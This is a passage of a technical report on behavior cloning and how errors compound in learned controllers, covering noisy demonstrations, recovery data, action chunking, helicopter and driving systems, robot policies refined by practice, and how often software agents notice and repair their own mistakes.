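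The undisturbed demonstrations are also necessary. Suppose a person controls the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and removes any deviation in one step, and the added noise is always +0.1 or −0.1. After the first step, every recorded state is 0.1 away from zero. Without noise, the person would stay at exactly zero, but the recordings contain no examples there. A clone could therefore fit them perfectly and still push the state away from zero. One undisturbed demonstration would expose this mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with ordinary random noise when there are many controls, because the combined noise is then almost never close to zero.

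In simulations on HalfCheetah, noisy demonstrations collected all at once worked about as well as DAgger and DART, which both adjust to the clone as they collect data. On Humanoid, the two adaptive methods sometimes did worse than the noisy demonstrations. Training on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic at the highest noise level. The share of undisturbed demonstrations mattered little once there were enough noisy ones.

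Laskey and colleagues found that equal, independent noise on every control worked poorly, but Zhang and colleagues later found it sufficient. The amount of noise may explain the difference. Laskey and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each control, while Zhang and colleagues' strongest noise was about 0.4 per control on HalfCheetah and 0.06 on Humanoid.

### Demonstrating recoveries on purpose

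A person can also demonstrate recoveries directly. *RaC* (2025) treats recovery as another skill to demonstrate, and deliberately collects more recoveries alongside complete demonstrations. *EgoRecovery* (2026) measures most clearly what such data add, by starting a robot in failed configurations and counting how often it recovers.

| Training data | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| 50 successful robot demonstrations | 0% |
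| The same, plus 300 successful human demonstrations | 0% |
| 50 successful robot demonstrations, plus 300 human recoveries | 9% |
| 50 successful robot demonstrations, plus 50 robot recoveries | 53% |
| The same, plus 300 human recoveries | 71% |
| The same data, with a network designed to use the human recoveries | 85% |

The 300 additional successes in the second row added nothing, so the amount of data is not the explanation. Human recoveries helped little until the robot had some recoveries of its own. The test failures were the same general kind as those in the robot's recovery data, so the rates may be lower for unfamiliar failures.

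Recovery data have a smaller effect on ordinary success rates, because many attempts never go wrong. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) gave two copies of one robot policy the same amount of further training, one with recovery examples and one without. Over the same 100 scenes, the copy trained with recovery examples succeeded 88% of the time and the other 78%. It succeeded in 18 scenes where the other failed, and failed in eight where the other succeeded. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7.5% of the time. The experiment used one training run per condition.

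Further training on ordinary demonstrations can sometimes provide most of the benefit of adding examples of recovery from failure. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry in simulated housework, where the demonstrations contained almost no recoveries and one failed grasp could end an attempt. The team restored the simulator to moments when the robot had failed and generated recoveries from those points. This raised a specialized policy's success rate at turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60 and 75%. Human corrections helped on another task. But the main policy closed most of the gap without recovery data as it trained for longer, and the team concluded that such data had probably been most useful for undertrained models.

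A driving clone in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) also recovered without dedicated recovery data, steering back after it left the road in simulation and resuming its route. Its demonstrator was an autopilot whose recordings included corrections of small disturbances, and the author suggests that the clone generalized from these to larger ones. The author saw these recoveries during test drives but did not measure how often they happened. A proposed follow-up would start the car at offsets up to 12 times those in the demonstrations and measure how often and how quickly it recovers.

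### Committing to several actions at once

Modern robot policies often use action chunking, in which the network predicts several future actions at once and the robot carries out some or all of them before the network observes the state again. Chunking often improves control in clones, even though it should make control worse by delaying the feedback needed to correct deviations.

Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking prevents compounding error on a plant that is stable by itself. The proof assumes that the clone responds smoothly and that each chunk contains the actions the clone's rule would produce on some imagined plant that the rule keeps stable. The imagined plant need not resemble the real one. If the chunk is long enough, the clone and the real plant form a stable loop, and the total squared deviation is at most a constant times the squared prediction error, whatever the horizon.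 The clone can't react to the effects of its mistakes during a chunk, so the plant has time to damp them.

The trade-off shows up in a plant with one number:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

The human removes any deviation in one step with u = −ax. The clone's gain is too high by e, so its first action turns a deviation of 1 into −e. The rest of its chunk is zeros because the human it learned from finished in one step. The plant then multiplies the remaining deviation by a at every step until the clone observes the state again, so after a chunk of L steps the deviation's size is e·a^(L−1).

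The table shows how much of an initial deviation of 1 remains after 16 steps.

| Chunk length | Stable plant (a = 0.8), poor clone (e = 1.1) | Unstable plant (a = 1.2), poor clone (e = 1.1) | Unstable plant (a = 1.2), good clone (e = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 9.2 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 13 | 0.0009 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 17 | 1.5 |

On the stable plant, a two-step chunk is enough to make a clone that amplifies deviations shrink them instead. A clone with an error of 10 would need 12 steps, and one with an error of 100 would need 22, so the required length grows only with the logarithm of the error. On the unstable plant, chunking makes the poor clone worse, and a long enough chunk makes even the good one fail. If a gust hits the unstable plant during the first step of an eight-step chunk, the deviation it causes grows to 3.6 times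 its original size before the clone's next observation.

The stable plant would have reduced the deviation to 0.03 without a controller, slightly below the deviation that remained with the best chunked clone. Chunking works here because it lets the plant's own stability reduce the deviation. The clone has not learned the human's ability to remove a deviation in one step.

Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions in simulation. They used a six-variable version of the plant that Simchowitz and colleagues designed to make imitation fail. All the clones fitted the expert almost perfectly, but the errors of the clone that observed the plant at every step still grew exponentially. Longer action chunks reduced this growth.

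The next experiment used robomimic's tool-hanging task. To rule out explanations based on human memory or inconsistency, the researchers used an expert program trained on the human data, with the full state visible and no randomness in its actions. Slightly longer chunks still improved success sharply. The number of actions the robot carried out before looking again had a larger effect than the number it predicted. Success declined beyond a certain chunk length, as expected, since a chunk of 32 actions leaves the robot without feedback for about 1.6 seconds.

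Chunking suits the robot arm because the clone only outputs target positions, and a fast controller inside the robot moves the arm to them, so the system the clone controls is already stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has no such controller and isn't stable, and chunking failed badly on it. Adding noise during demonstrations helped on both robots, but it combines poorly with long chunks. A network that predicts many actions from one state has no information about the disturbances that occur in between, so it can't predict the expert's corrections to them.

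*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) complicates the stability explanation. Goyal added a small error to an action and measured whether its effect grew or shrank, first while the robot finished the chunk and then while the policy took a new observation and replanned. Neither the plant nor replanning consistently shrank the error, and when the plant amplified it, replanning rarely reversed the growth. If the plant often fails to damp errors, Zhang and colleagues' theorem can't explain all of chunking's success.

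Chunking also isn't necessary to limit compounding error, because Lazzati and colleagues proved the same bound for policies that act on old observations as for chunked ones. They proved that, on smooth plants in general, a chunked policy's error can still grow exponentially in the worst case, though more slowly. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' guarantee, which covers only plants that are stable by themselves.

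*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* notes that acting for long stretches without feedback is largely limited to imitation learning. The best robot controllers built with reinforcement learning, or by planning with a model, replan as fast as they can. Goyal recommends training clones on deliberate disturbances so that they learn to react, because ordinary imitation doesn't reliably teach them to.

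## Helicopters, cars and robots that learned from people

Few working machines that learned from people stay stable through copying alone. Helicopter researchers copied the maneuver from the pilot but computed the corrections themselves. Car researchers made up examples of deviations that careful drivers rarely get into, and robot companies now have their machines practice after copying people.

### A pilot's roll as a short script

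Model helicopters are unstable, but expert pilots can roll and loop them by remote control. Gavrilets (2003), in *Autonomous Aerobatic Maneuvering of Miniature Helicopters*, studied how they do it by recording stick movements and the motion of a helicopter with a five-foot rotor.

The pilot flew each type of maneuver in much the same way every time and made few continuous corrections. The pilot moved a control to a new position within 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, held it there, and moved it again when the helicopter reached a certain angle. In a roll, the pilot pushed the sideways control all the way over and started to release it about 50 degrees before the helicopter was level again. The pilot also varied the rotor's thrust roughly as the cosine of the bank angle, which gives normal thrust when the helicopter is upright, none when it is on its side, and reversed thrust when it is upside down. This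 style of flying resembles the precognitive control that McRuer and Krendel described, in which a practiced sequence runs with little feedback.

Simply replaying the stick movements would not have given consistent rolls, because disturbances push an unstable helicopter onto a different path each time. Gavrilets therefore added feedback controllers that made the helicopter rotate at whatever rate the pilot commanded. The pilot's strategy stayed the same with these controllers switched on, so Gavrilets could turn the commanded rates into a script. For a roll, the computer does the following:

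1. Raise the commanded roll rate to 165 degrees per second over 0.3 seconds.
2. Hold that rate until the helicopter has turned through 310 degrees.
3. Lower the command to zero over 0.2 seconds.
4. Keep it at zero for another 0.2 seconds to stop the roll.

The falling command in step 3 accounts for about 17 of the last 50 degrees. The other 33 come from the helicopter's response lagging the command by about 0.2 seconds while it rolls at 165 degrees per second. Like the take-off rule in the 1992 flight clones, the script uses an angle that is right only for a particular delay.

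Waiting for an angle is a simple kind of feedback. If the helicopter rolled 10% more slowly than usual, a script that ran on a timer would leave it 36 degrees short of level, but one that waited for the roll to reach 310 degrees would leave it only about 5 degrees short.

Conventional controllers, which Gavrilets designed from a mathematical model of the helicopter, correct the remaining error. They level the helicopter before each maneuver and return it to steady flight afterward. Gavrilets, Mettler and Feron describe the same division in *Human-inspired control logic for automated maneuvering of miniature helicopter*, with a pilot-inspired script for the maneuver and conventional control before and after it. To build the model, Gavrilets relied on simple test inputs such as steps and pulses, partly because a pilot's feedback makes the usual frequency measurements less accurate.

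In flight, the automatic roll changed the helicopter's heading, speed and altitude only slightly. In a split-S, a half roll followed by a half loop, the helicopter dropped 30 meters and came out within 5 degrees of the opposite heading. It could also go straight from a split-S into another maneuver. Gavrilets knew of no earlier aerobatics by a helicopter under full computer control. The script controls the helicopter's rotation rate but not its position, so strong wind can change where a maneuver ends.

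### Working out what the pilot meant to fly

Researchers at Stanford also separated the maneuver from the corrections. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used a pilot's flights to help find a model of the helicopter and a cost function, which scores how good a flight is. An algorithm then computed the controls. But the researchers had to specify the desired path by hand, and for some maneuvers they could not. Every path they wrote failed for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum.

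In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng instead inferred the path from demonstrations. An expert flew each maneuver or airshow about ten times, and the researchers usually kept the best five or so. Even the best flights had errors, but the errors differed between flights.

Averaging the flights moment by moment would not remove these errors, because the pilot's timing varies from flight to flight. If two identical two-second rolls start one second apart, their average turns at half speed for the first second, full speed for the next, and half speed for the third. Neither demonstration contains this roll, and the helicopter may be unable to fly it without losing height.

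The Stanford program treats the flight the pilot intended as an unknown to be estimated:

z(t+1) = f(z(t)) + b(t) + noise

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + d(j) + noise

Here z is the state and controls of the intended flight, and f is a rough model of the helicopter fitted to 20 minutes of flying. The term b is a slowly changing correction to that model. In the second equation, y(j) is what was recorded at moment j of a demonstration, τ(j) is the matching moment in the intended flight, and d is the helicopter's slow drift away from where the pilot wanted it. The first equation keeps the estimated flight close to one the helicopter can fly, and the second models each demonstration as a mistimed, drifting and noisy copy of the intended flight.

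The program alternates between aligning each demonstration with its current estimate of the intended flight and using the aligned demonstrations to improve that estimate. The researchers could also add what they knew about a maneuver, for example that a flip should stay in one place. In two loops from one airshow, the inferred path was rounder and more regular than the pilot's, although the researchers had not specified that loops should be round.

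This is a more deliberate version of the clean-up effect. Like the indirect crane clones, the Stanford program estimates where the pilot was trying to go, not how the pilot responded. It also has a separate term for slow drift.

A linear-quadratic regulator, the type of controller that Suc and Bratko gave their crane clones, computes how to correct the helicopter's errors from the model instead of learning this from the pilot. Twenty times a second, it plans the next two seconds of control from the helicopter's actual state.

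On its first attempt at one airshow, the helicopter was typically 3.29 meters from the target path. The error fell to 1.75 meters after the researchers improved the model with data from the helicopter's own flights. In repeated rolls, its position varied by about 2.3 meters, compared with 4.6 meters under the older controller with a handwritten path. The tic-toc worked on the first try. The expert agreed that the computer flew better than he had in the demonstrations.

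On a calm day, the helicopter could complete an airshow using only feedback rules computed beforehand, though less accurately than when it planned ahead during flight. In winds of around 20 miles per hour, some maneuvers were possible only with planning. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed the helicopter so far away that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back. A controller with a model and a target can work out such a recovery without seeing a pilot do it.

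The same approach worked for autorotation, the technique for landing a helicopter after engine failure. The pilot descends so that air flowing through the rotor keeps it turning, then uses the rotor's stored energy to slow down just above the ground. Abbeel and colleagues took typical speeds for the descent from the pilot's flights and adapted the pilot's best demonstration for the final slowdown. The helicopter made 25 automatic landings without damage. If each landing had the same chance of failing, 25 successes would rule out a failure rate above about 11% with 95% confidence.

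In a maneuver called chaos, the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning. The pilot demonstrated only the flips. The researchers changed the controller so that it steered the rotor's plane regardless of which way the nose pointed, then added a spin of 320 degrees per second. A clone of the pilot's stick movements during flips could not have flown this maneuver, because the spin keeps changing the direction in which each stick movement tilts the helicopter.

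All of this is consistent with Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem, which applies to learners that have only recordings. The Stanford helicopter's controller also had a model of the helicopter's dynamics and an explicit target. Abbeel and colleagues note that the regulator has standard stability margins, but they don't prove that it can handle changes in weight, engine or air density. They cite its many successful flights instead.

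### Inventing mistakes for cars

A car is easier to keep stable than a helicopter, but a careful driver makes few large corrections for a clone to copy. *ALVINN* (1989) describes a neural network that steered a van using camera and range-finder images. In it, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University warned that a network learning from a person would need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

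Pomerleau trained the 1989 network on 1,200 computer-generated views of roads, each paired with a calculated steering direction, rather than on a driver's steering. The network then drove the van along a 400-meter path at about half a meter per second.

By 1991, ALVINN could learn by watching a person drive. For each camera image, the program created 14 more by shifting and rotating the view, as if the van were out of position. It had no recording of what the driver would have done there, so it calculated the steering needed to rejoin the driver's path some distance ahead. If that point is L meters away and y meters to the side, the required curvature is

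curvature = 2y / L²

Suppose a car is half a meter off course. Aiming for a point 20 meters ahead gives a turn with a radius of 400 meters, while aiming 10 meters ahead gives a radius of 100 meters, a correction four times as strong. The driver supplied the path, but the engineer set the gain by choosing L, the distance to the aiming point. A network trained this way may correct deviations very well without having learned how strongly the driver would correct them.

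Nearly three decades later, researchers at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, had far more data. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of driving. A separate system identified the road and other vehicles, and a conventional controller followed the path the network chose. Even with this data and help, ordinary cloning still could not handle complex situations.

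The researchers altered some of the recordings by moving and turning the car midway along its path, then fitting a smooth curve from there back to where the driver ended up. This let the network learn to recover from positions the driver had never been in. Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road, so the researchers added penalties for those outcomes instead of training the network only to copy. They also hid the car's past motion in some examples, which stopped the network from relying on the copycat shortcut. The final network drove a real car.

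The failure of training on 30 million ordinary examples fits the first section's point that more recordings of small deviations may not teach a clone to correct large ones. But ChauffeurNet does not show that the altered paths alone solved the problem, because they changed which states the network saw while the added penalties also changed what it was learning.

Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, tested clones in a simulator. The clones performed complex maneuvers, even in places they had not seen, and achieved the best results at the time. However, they had trouble with moving objects, overfitted to common situations, and varied from one training run to another. Some stopped and never started again, like the clone in the red-light example. Codevilla and colleagues concluded that cloning needed more research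 before it could be used on real roads.

At Waymo, Yiren Lu, Justin Fu and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). Their network learned from over 100,000 miles of human driving and also practiced in simulation, with a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that were common in the recordings. In the hardest group of situations, the combination reduced failures by more than 38%. This is consistent with Spencer and colleagues' result that a simulator can make up for states that are rare in the recordings.

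Recent driving systems still combine human recordings with further training. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) learns to predict the paths human drivers took and to write out reasons for its decisions. A later round of reinforcement learning rewards good reasons and actions that match them, so its gains can't be attributed to better recovery alone. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a program that searches the driverless fleet's records for poor decisions. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains on them and checks the result in simulation. Like DAgger, this collects states that the car itself got into, but the better action does not have to come from a person at the wheel. Neither account shows how much of the final system's stability comes from human driving.

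### Robots that practice after copying

Large robot policies are now trained in a similar sequence. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It usually learns first from teleoperation, in which people move the robot's arms remotely while a computer records the images and commands.

The most detailed recent report on what practice adds comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many types of robot. They then gave the model demonstrations of a particular task, such as making espresso, and let a two-armed robot practice it:

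1. The robot attempts the task, and a person records whether it succeeded. During some attempts, an expert operator watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain before the task is done, with a large penalty for attempts that fail.
3. A program uses these predictions to label each recorded action as positive or negative.
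4. The main model trains on everything, including the failures, and receives the label as an extra input. When it later performs the task, it always receives the positive label.

In a simplified form, the score behind the label is

score = predicted steps left before − steps taken − predicted steps left after

Suppose a robot folding a shirt has 1,000 predicted steps left. If it takes 50 steps and the prediction falls to 900, the score is +50. If it drops the shirt during those steps and the prediction rises to 1,200, the score is −250. Picking the shirt up again might take another 50 steps and lower the prediction to 1,050, for a score of +100. The recovery counts as a good example even though the robot is now further behind than when it started. (The real cutoff between positive and negative varies by task.)

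Ordinary cloning can't use the robot's failed attempts this way, because it would copy the drop along with the recovery. Keeping only successful attempts might discard both.

The table shows what the robot practiced in three of the experiments. Each had two rounds of practice.

| Task | Attempts per round | Human corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 | None | Over 90% success after one round; 50% more items per hour after two |
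| Assemble boxes | 960 | In 360 attempts | Twice as many boxes per hour; about 90% success at folding and labeling |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar up | 600 | None | 97% success |

In the last experiment, the shirt always started in a position that often led the earlier model to fold it with the collar down. Practice almost eliminated that mistake without new demonstrations or corrections. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can change a specific habit, but the fixed starting position makes the test narrow.

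On espresso and mixed laundry, practice and corrections together more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a model trained only on demonstrations. Final success was above 90% on every main task except the mixed laundry, which the researchers scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

The demonstration-only model had learned to use the positive and negative labels during its initial training, so it was already more than an ordinary clone. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the robot's own experience, including corrections, more than the effect of reinforcement learning as a whole. Two other reinforcement learning methods did much worse with the same practice data, so how the model uses that data also matters.

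The results show less about what the operators' corrections added. In the shirt-folding experiments, some large gains came without corrections. In box assembly, the robot had both corrections and unaided practice, and the main comparisons include neither a version trained on the corrections alone nor one that received the same amount of extra human demonstration.

### Where practice departs from the theorems

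DAgger's guarantee assumes that an expert can supply the right action in every state the clone reaches. Amin and colleagues found real operators less reliable. Taking over from a moving robot disrupts the task, the quality of corrections varies, and corrections teach little about subtler qualities such as speed. They think corrections are most useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot actions it would not try by itself. But their method labels every correction as positive, so it has no protection against poor ones.

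They also write that imitation can at best equal the demonstrations. The helicopter experiments suggest a narrower claim. A policy that perfectly reproduced the pilot's behavior would fly no better than the pilot, but a program that combines several flawed demonstrations can find a better target than any of them. Whether the helicopter reaches that target depends on the controller.

Success rates on long tasks also show that most robot errors can't be as serious as the worst-case theorems allow. In the espresso task, the robot received 50 commands per second for up to 200 seconds, or as many as 10,000 commands. If every wrong command ruined the drink, as every swerve on the causeway put the car in the water, a 90% success rate would allow only about one wrong command in 95,000. Even if one prediction covered a full second, only about one prediction in 1,900 could be wrong. It is much more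 likely that the robot makes many small errors that don't matter or disappear.

The equipment helps with this because the model only commands joint positions and, as with the robomimic arm, does not have to keep the arms stable. A cup put down slightly off target usually stays there, whereas a helicopter that tilts slightly starts to drift. Many of the robot's errors therefore persist without growing, and the robot can correct them the next time it tries to grasp the cup.

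In box assembly, most failures happened because the robot ran out of time, so failures don't necessarily mean that deviations grew. A slow or hesitant policy can lose much of the operator's skill without making the arms unstable.

Physical Intelligence also ran the robot for 13 hours making espresso drinks, and for more than two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home. These are useful tests of reliability, but each new drink begins from a similar state, so an error in one need not affect the next. Bagnell's effective horizon is probably closer to the length of one drink, or even one grasp, than to several hours.

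### A robot on the car production line

Google DeepMind released a model for similar work in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports on a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik at working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers, succeeding 96% of the time. That is the success rate of two models working together, since one kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

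DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the production line. A 96% success rate would be compatible with a true rate of about 87 to 99% if there were 50 trials, or about 94 to 97% if there were 500. DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 real tasks in the laboratory and reported success rates 30 to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. Without the baseline figures, a 100% improvement could mean going from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that, by DeepMind's own figures, the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, was slow and clumsy on the fiddliest tasks.

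DeepMind's 2025 technical report on the first Gemini Robotics model described thousands of hours of teleoperated demonstrations, but later models in the family may have been trained on a different mixture, so the 96% isn't a reliable measure of behavior cloning. A high success rate also doesn't show what the robot does when someone bumps its arm or a bracket slips.

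## Software agents trained on recorded human work

Agents that use computers also learn from recordings, but they start with far more knowledge than a robot policy or a decision tree because each is built around a language model, a network already trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model outputs actions, such as clicking, typing, running a command or editing code, and the result of each action becomes part of its next input. Developers train the model to reproduce actions recorded from people or from stronger models. They call this supervised fine-tuning, but it is behavior cloning, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues note in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025).

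### A plant that waits

The plant is now the state of a computer, including its open windows, files and settings. A deviation is a state from which continuing the plan would no longer complete the task. Correcting it means noticing the mistake and undoing it or working around it. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent searching for flights on Delta's website. At step 3 the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It recognized the problem at step 5 and reopened the Delta site at step 8 to resume the search.

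This plant is in some ways easier to control than an aircraft. Most programs wait for the next action, so an agent can think for a minute without losing control. A wrong setting, like the heading error of the car in the first section, stays wrong but doesn't get worse by itself. Many actions have an undo command, although an agent can't unsend most emails or recover an overwritten file that has no backup. Most actions are also discrete, so a clone can match them exactly and the more favorable log-loss bounds can apply.

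A computer does nothing to remove an agent's error, so the agent has to make the whole correction, and it may not see that one is necessary. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Recovery* that a hidden configuration file can change while the screen looks the same. In their tests, they count an earlier state as restored only if the screen matches and replaying the remaining actions of a successful run from there still completes the task.

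Games are closer to flying, because the player has to keep acting. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) cloned people playing Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, at 20 actions per second. Videos of Minecraft are plentiful online but don't show which keys the player pressed, so the researchers used a small set of recordings with known actions to train a network that infers the actions from the video. They used this network to label a huge collection of online videos, then trained the clone on those. The clone could do some things in the game without further training. After more training with imitation and reinforcement learning, it could do tasks that reinforcement learning could not learn from scratch.

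### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right and a single wrong step ruins the task. If errors are independent, the chance of success over T steps is 0.99^T, which is 61% for 50 steps and 0.7% for 500. These are the conditions of the causeway example in the theorems, where no mistake can be undone. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, link these assumptions to a 2023 talk by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed."

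Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. With accuracy p per step, the length at which half of all attempts succeed is

length = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% extends this length from 69 steps to 693. Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect, because only 0.1% of the agent's steps then do lasting damage. With repairs at that rate, the agent completes 500 steps 61% of the time. The table assumes a 1% error rate throughout and ignores the extra steps that repairs take.

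| Share of errors repaired | Success over 50 steps | Over 500 steps | Over 5,000 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0 | 69 |
| 52% | 79% | 9% | almost 0 | 144 |
| 90% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 693 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 6,931 |

By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had already increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer in its test suite from 14 to 31 to measure recent models more precisely. If such a task takes an agent 500 steps and it succeeds half the time, no more than about 0.14% of its steps can contain a fatal error that it never repairs. The pessimistic argument is even harder to believe when applied to single tokens, because at 200 tokens per step, only one token in about 144,000 could be fatal. Most token choices are harmless,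 since an agent can word a comment or name a variable in many ways.

Success also declines more gradually with task length than it would if agents had a constant error rate. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If so, the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found them only a quarter to a sixth as long.

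Ord later concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success rate against task length can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curves even if the error rate stays constant within each task. For example, if an agent's fatal error rate is 0.1% per step on half its tasks and 3% on the rest, it succeeds on 48% of 100-step tasks and 41% of 200-step tasks. If the error rate were the same on all tasks, 48% success at 100 steps would mean 23% at 200.

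A step's accuracy also varies from task to task. In four experiments with two reasoning models, Zhao asked for either a certain number of steps or twice as many, and scored only the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time, largely because its prompt contained longer lists.

Errors also tend to cluster. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where independent errors would have given 33%. This suggests the model persisted in its mistakes. But the average over all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, whereas the same calculation on that average predicts about 34%. Clustered errors can't be the whole explanation, and the longer tasks may have been easier per step for some models.

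*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a better model of a long task, in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails with probability b. With illustrative values of 3% for q and 5% for b, 11% of runs survive 100 steps if r is zero. Halving q raises this to 31%. If q stays at 3%, a 10% chance of recovery at each step raises survival to 44%, and a 50% chance raises it to 77%.

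### How often agents recover

The 52% row in the table uses a repair rate measured by Duan and colleagues, who examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors and three researchers checked every one. The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors without outside help, often within a few steps. The rate was 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks, and it ranged from 46% to 66% among the three desktop agents. In 172 of the repairs, nothing in the record showed that the agent had noticed the error. An agent might, for instance, stop switching between two product pages and pick the right product without remarking that it had been repeating itself.

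A failed attempt can make the next one less likely to work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on the older model GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one had failed. Difficult edits are more likely to fail repeatedly, which may explain part of the drop.

Errors also become harder to repair as the agent builds on them. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected mistakes that agents had made on desktop tasks, replayed each run up to and beyond the mistake, and then let an agent take over. OpenCUA-32B, a model trained largely on human recordings, completed 45.5% of the tasks when it took over from a correct run, 37.2% when it took over one step after the mistake, and 25.9% when it took over five steps after. Although the software waits for the agent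 to act, noticing a mistake five steps late still does some of the damage that delay does in a cockpit.

An agent can notice an error and still fail to correct it. GPT-5.1 recognized about 34% of the errors in this test, whether it worked alone or let a smaller model, Jedi-7B, choose where to click. Five steps after the mistake, it completed 11% of the tasks alone and 29% with Jedi.

Bang and colleagues studied a narrower skill, returning the computer to an earlier state. They let an agent drift off course during a task it could normally complete, then either let it carry on or told it to restore a specific earlier state. Without the instruction, even the best agents seldom restored the earlier state, and EvoCUA-32B, a model specialized for computer use, did so less than 1% of the time. Telling the agents what to restore raised the rate by about 18 percentage points on average. Duan and colleagues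 report much more recovery, partly because they also count workarounds, such as finishing the task by another route.

### Learning from its own mistakes in the wrong way

A language model can usually read the record of its whole run, which should help it notice that something has gone wrong but can also mislead it. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

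To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later answers wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but a history full of errors lowered their accuracy too.

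One proposed explanation is that the model continues a text in the most likely way, as its original training taught it to. A text with many wrong sums probably continues with more wrong sums. In the robomimic experiments, a network with memory may have used recent actions to identify which operator it was copying. Similarly, a language model's own errors may make it more likely to continue the text as someone who makes errors would.

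Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right instead of continuing the text, or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the record. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step, or to check their answers, did not fully solve the problem, but removing old answers from the record helped.

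Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in one turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. If it corrected none of its errors, it made at most about one error per 10,000 steps.

Error messages can make agents more likely to repeat a mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that small language models tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed, because they copy it from their input. An error message that quoted the call made repetition about twice as likely, and telling the model not to repeat the call did not help. Describing the failure without quoting the call made repetition roughly half a million times less likely, and the models stopped repeating failed calls whenever they chose their most likely response.

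### What recordings of human work contain

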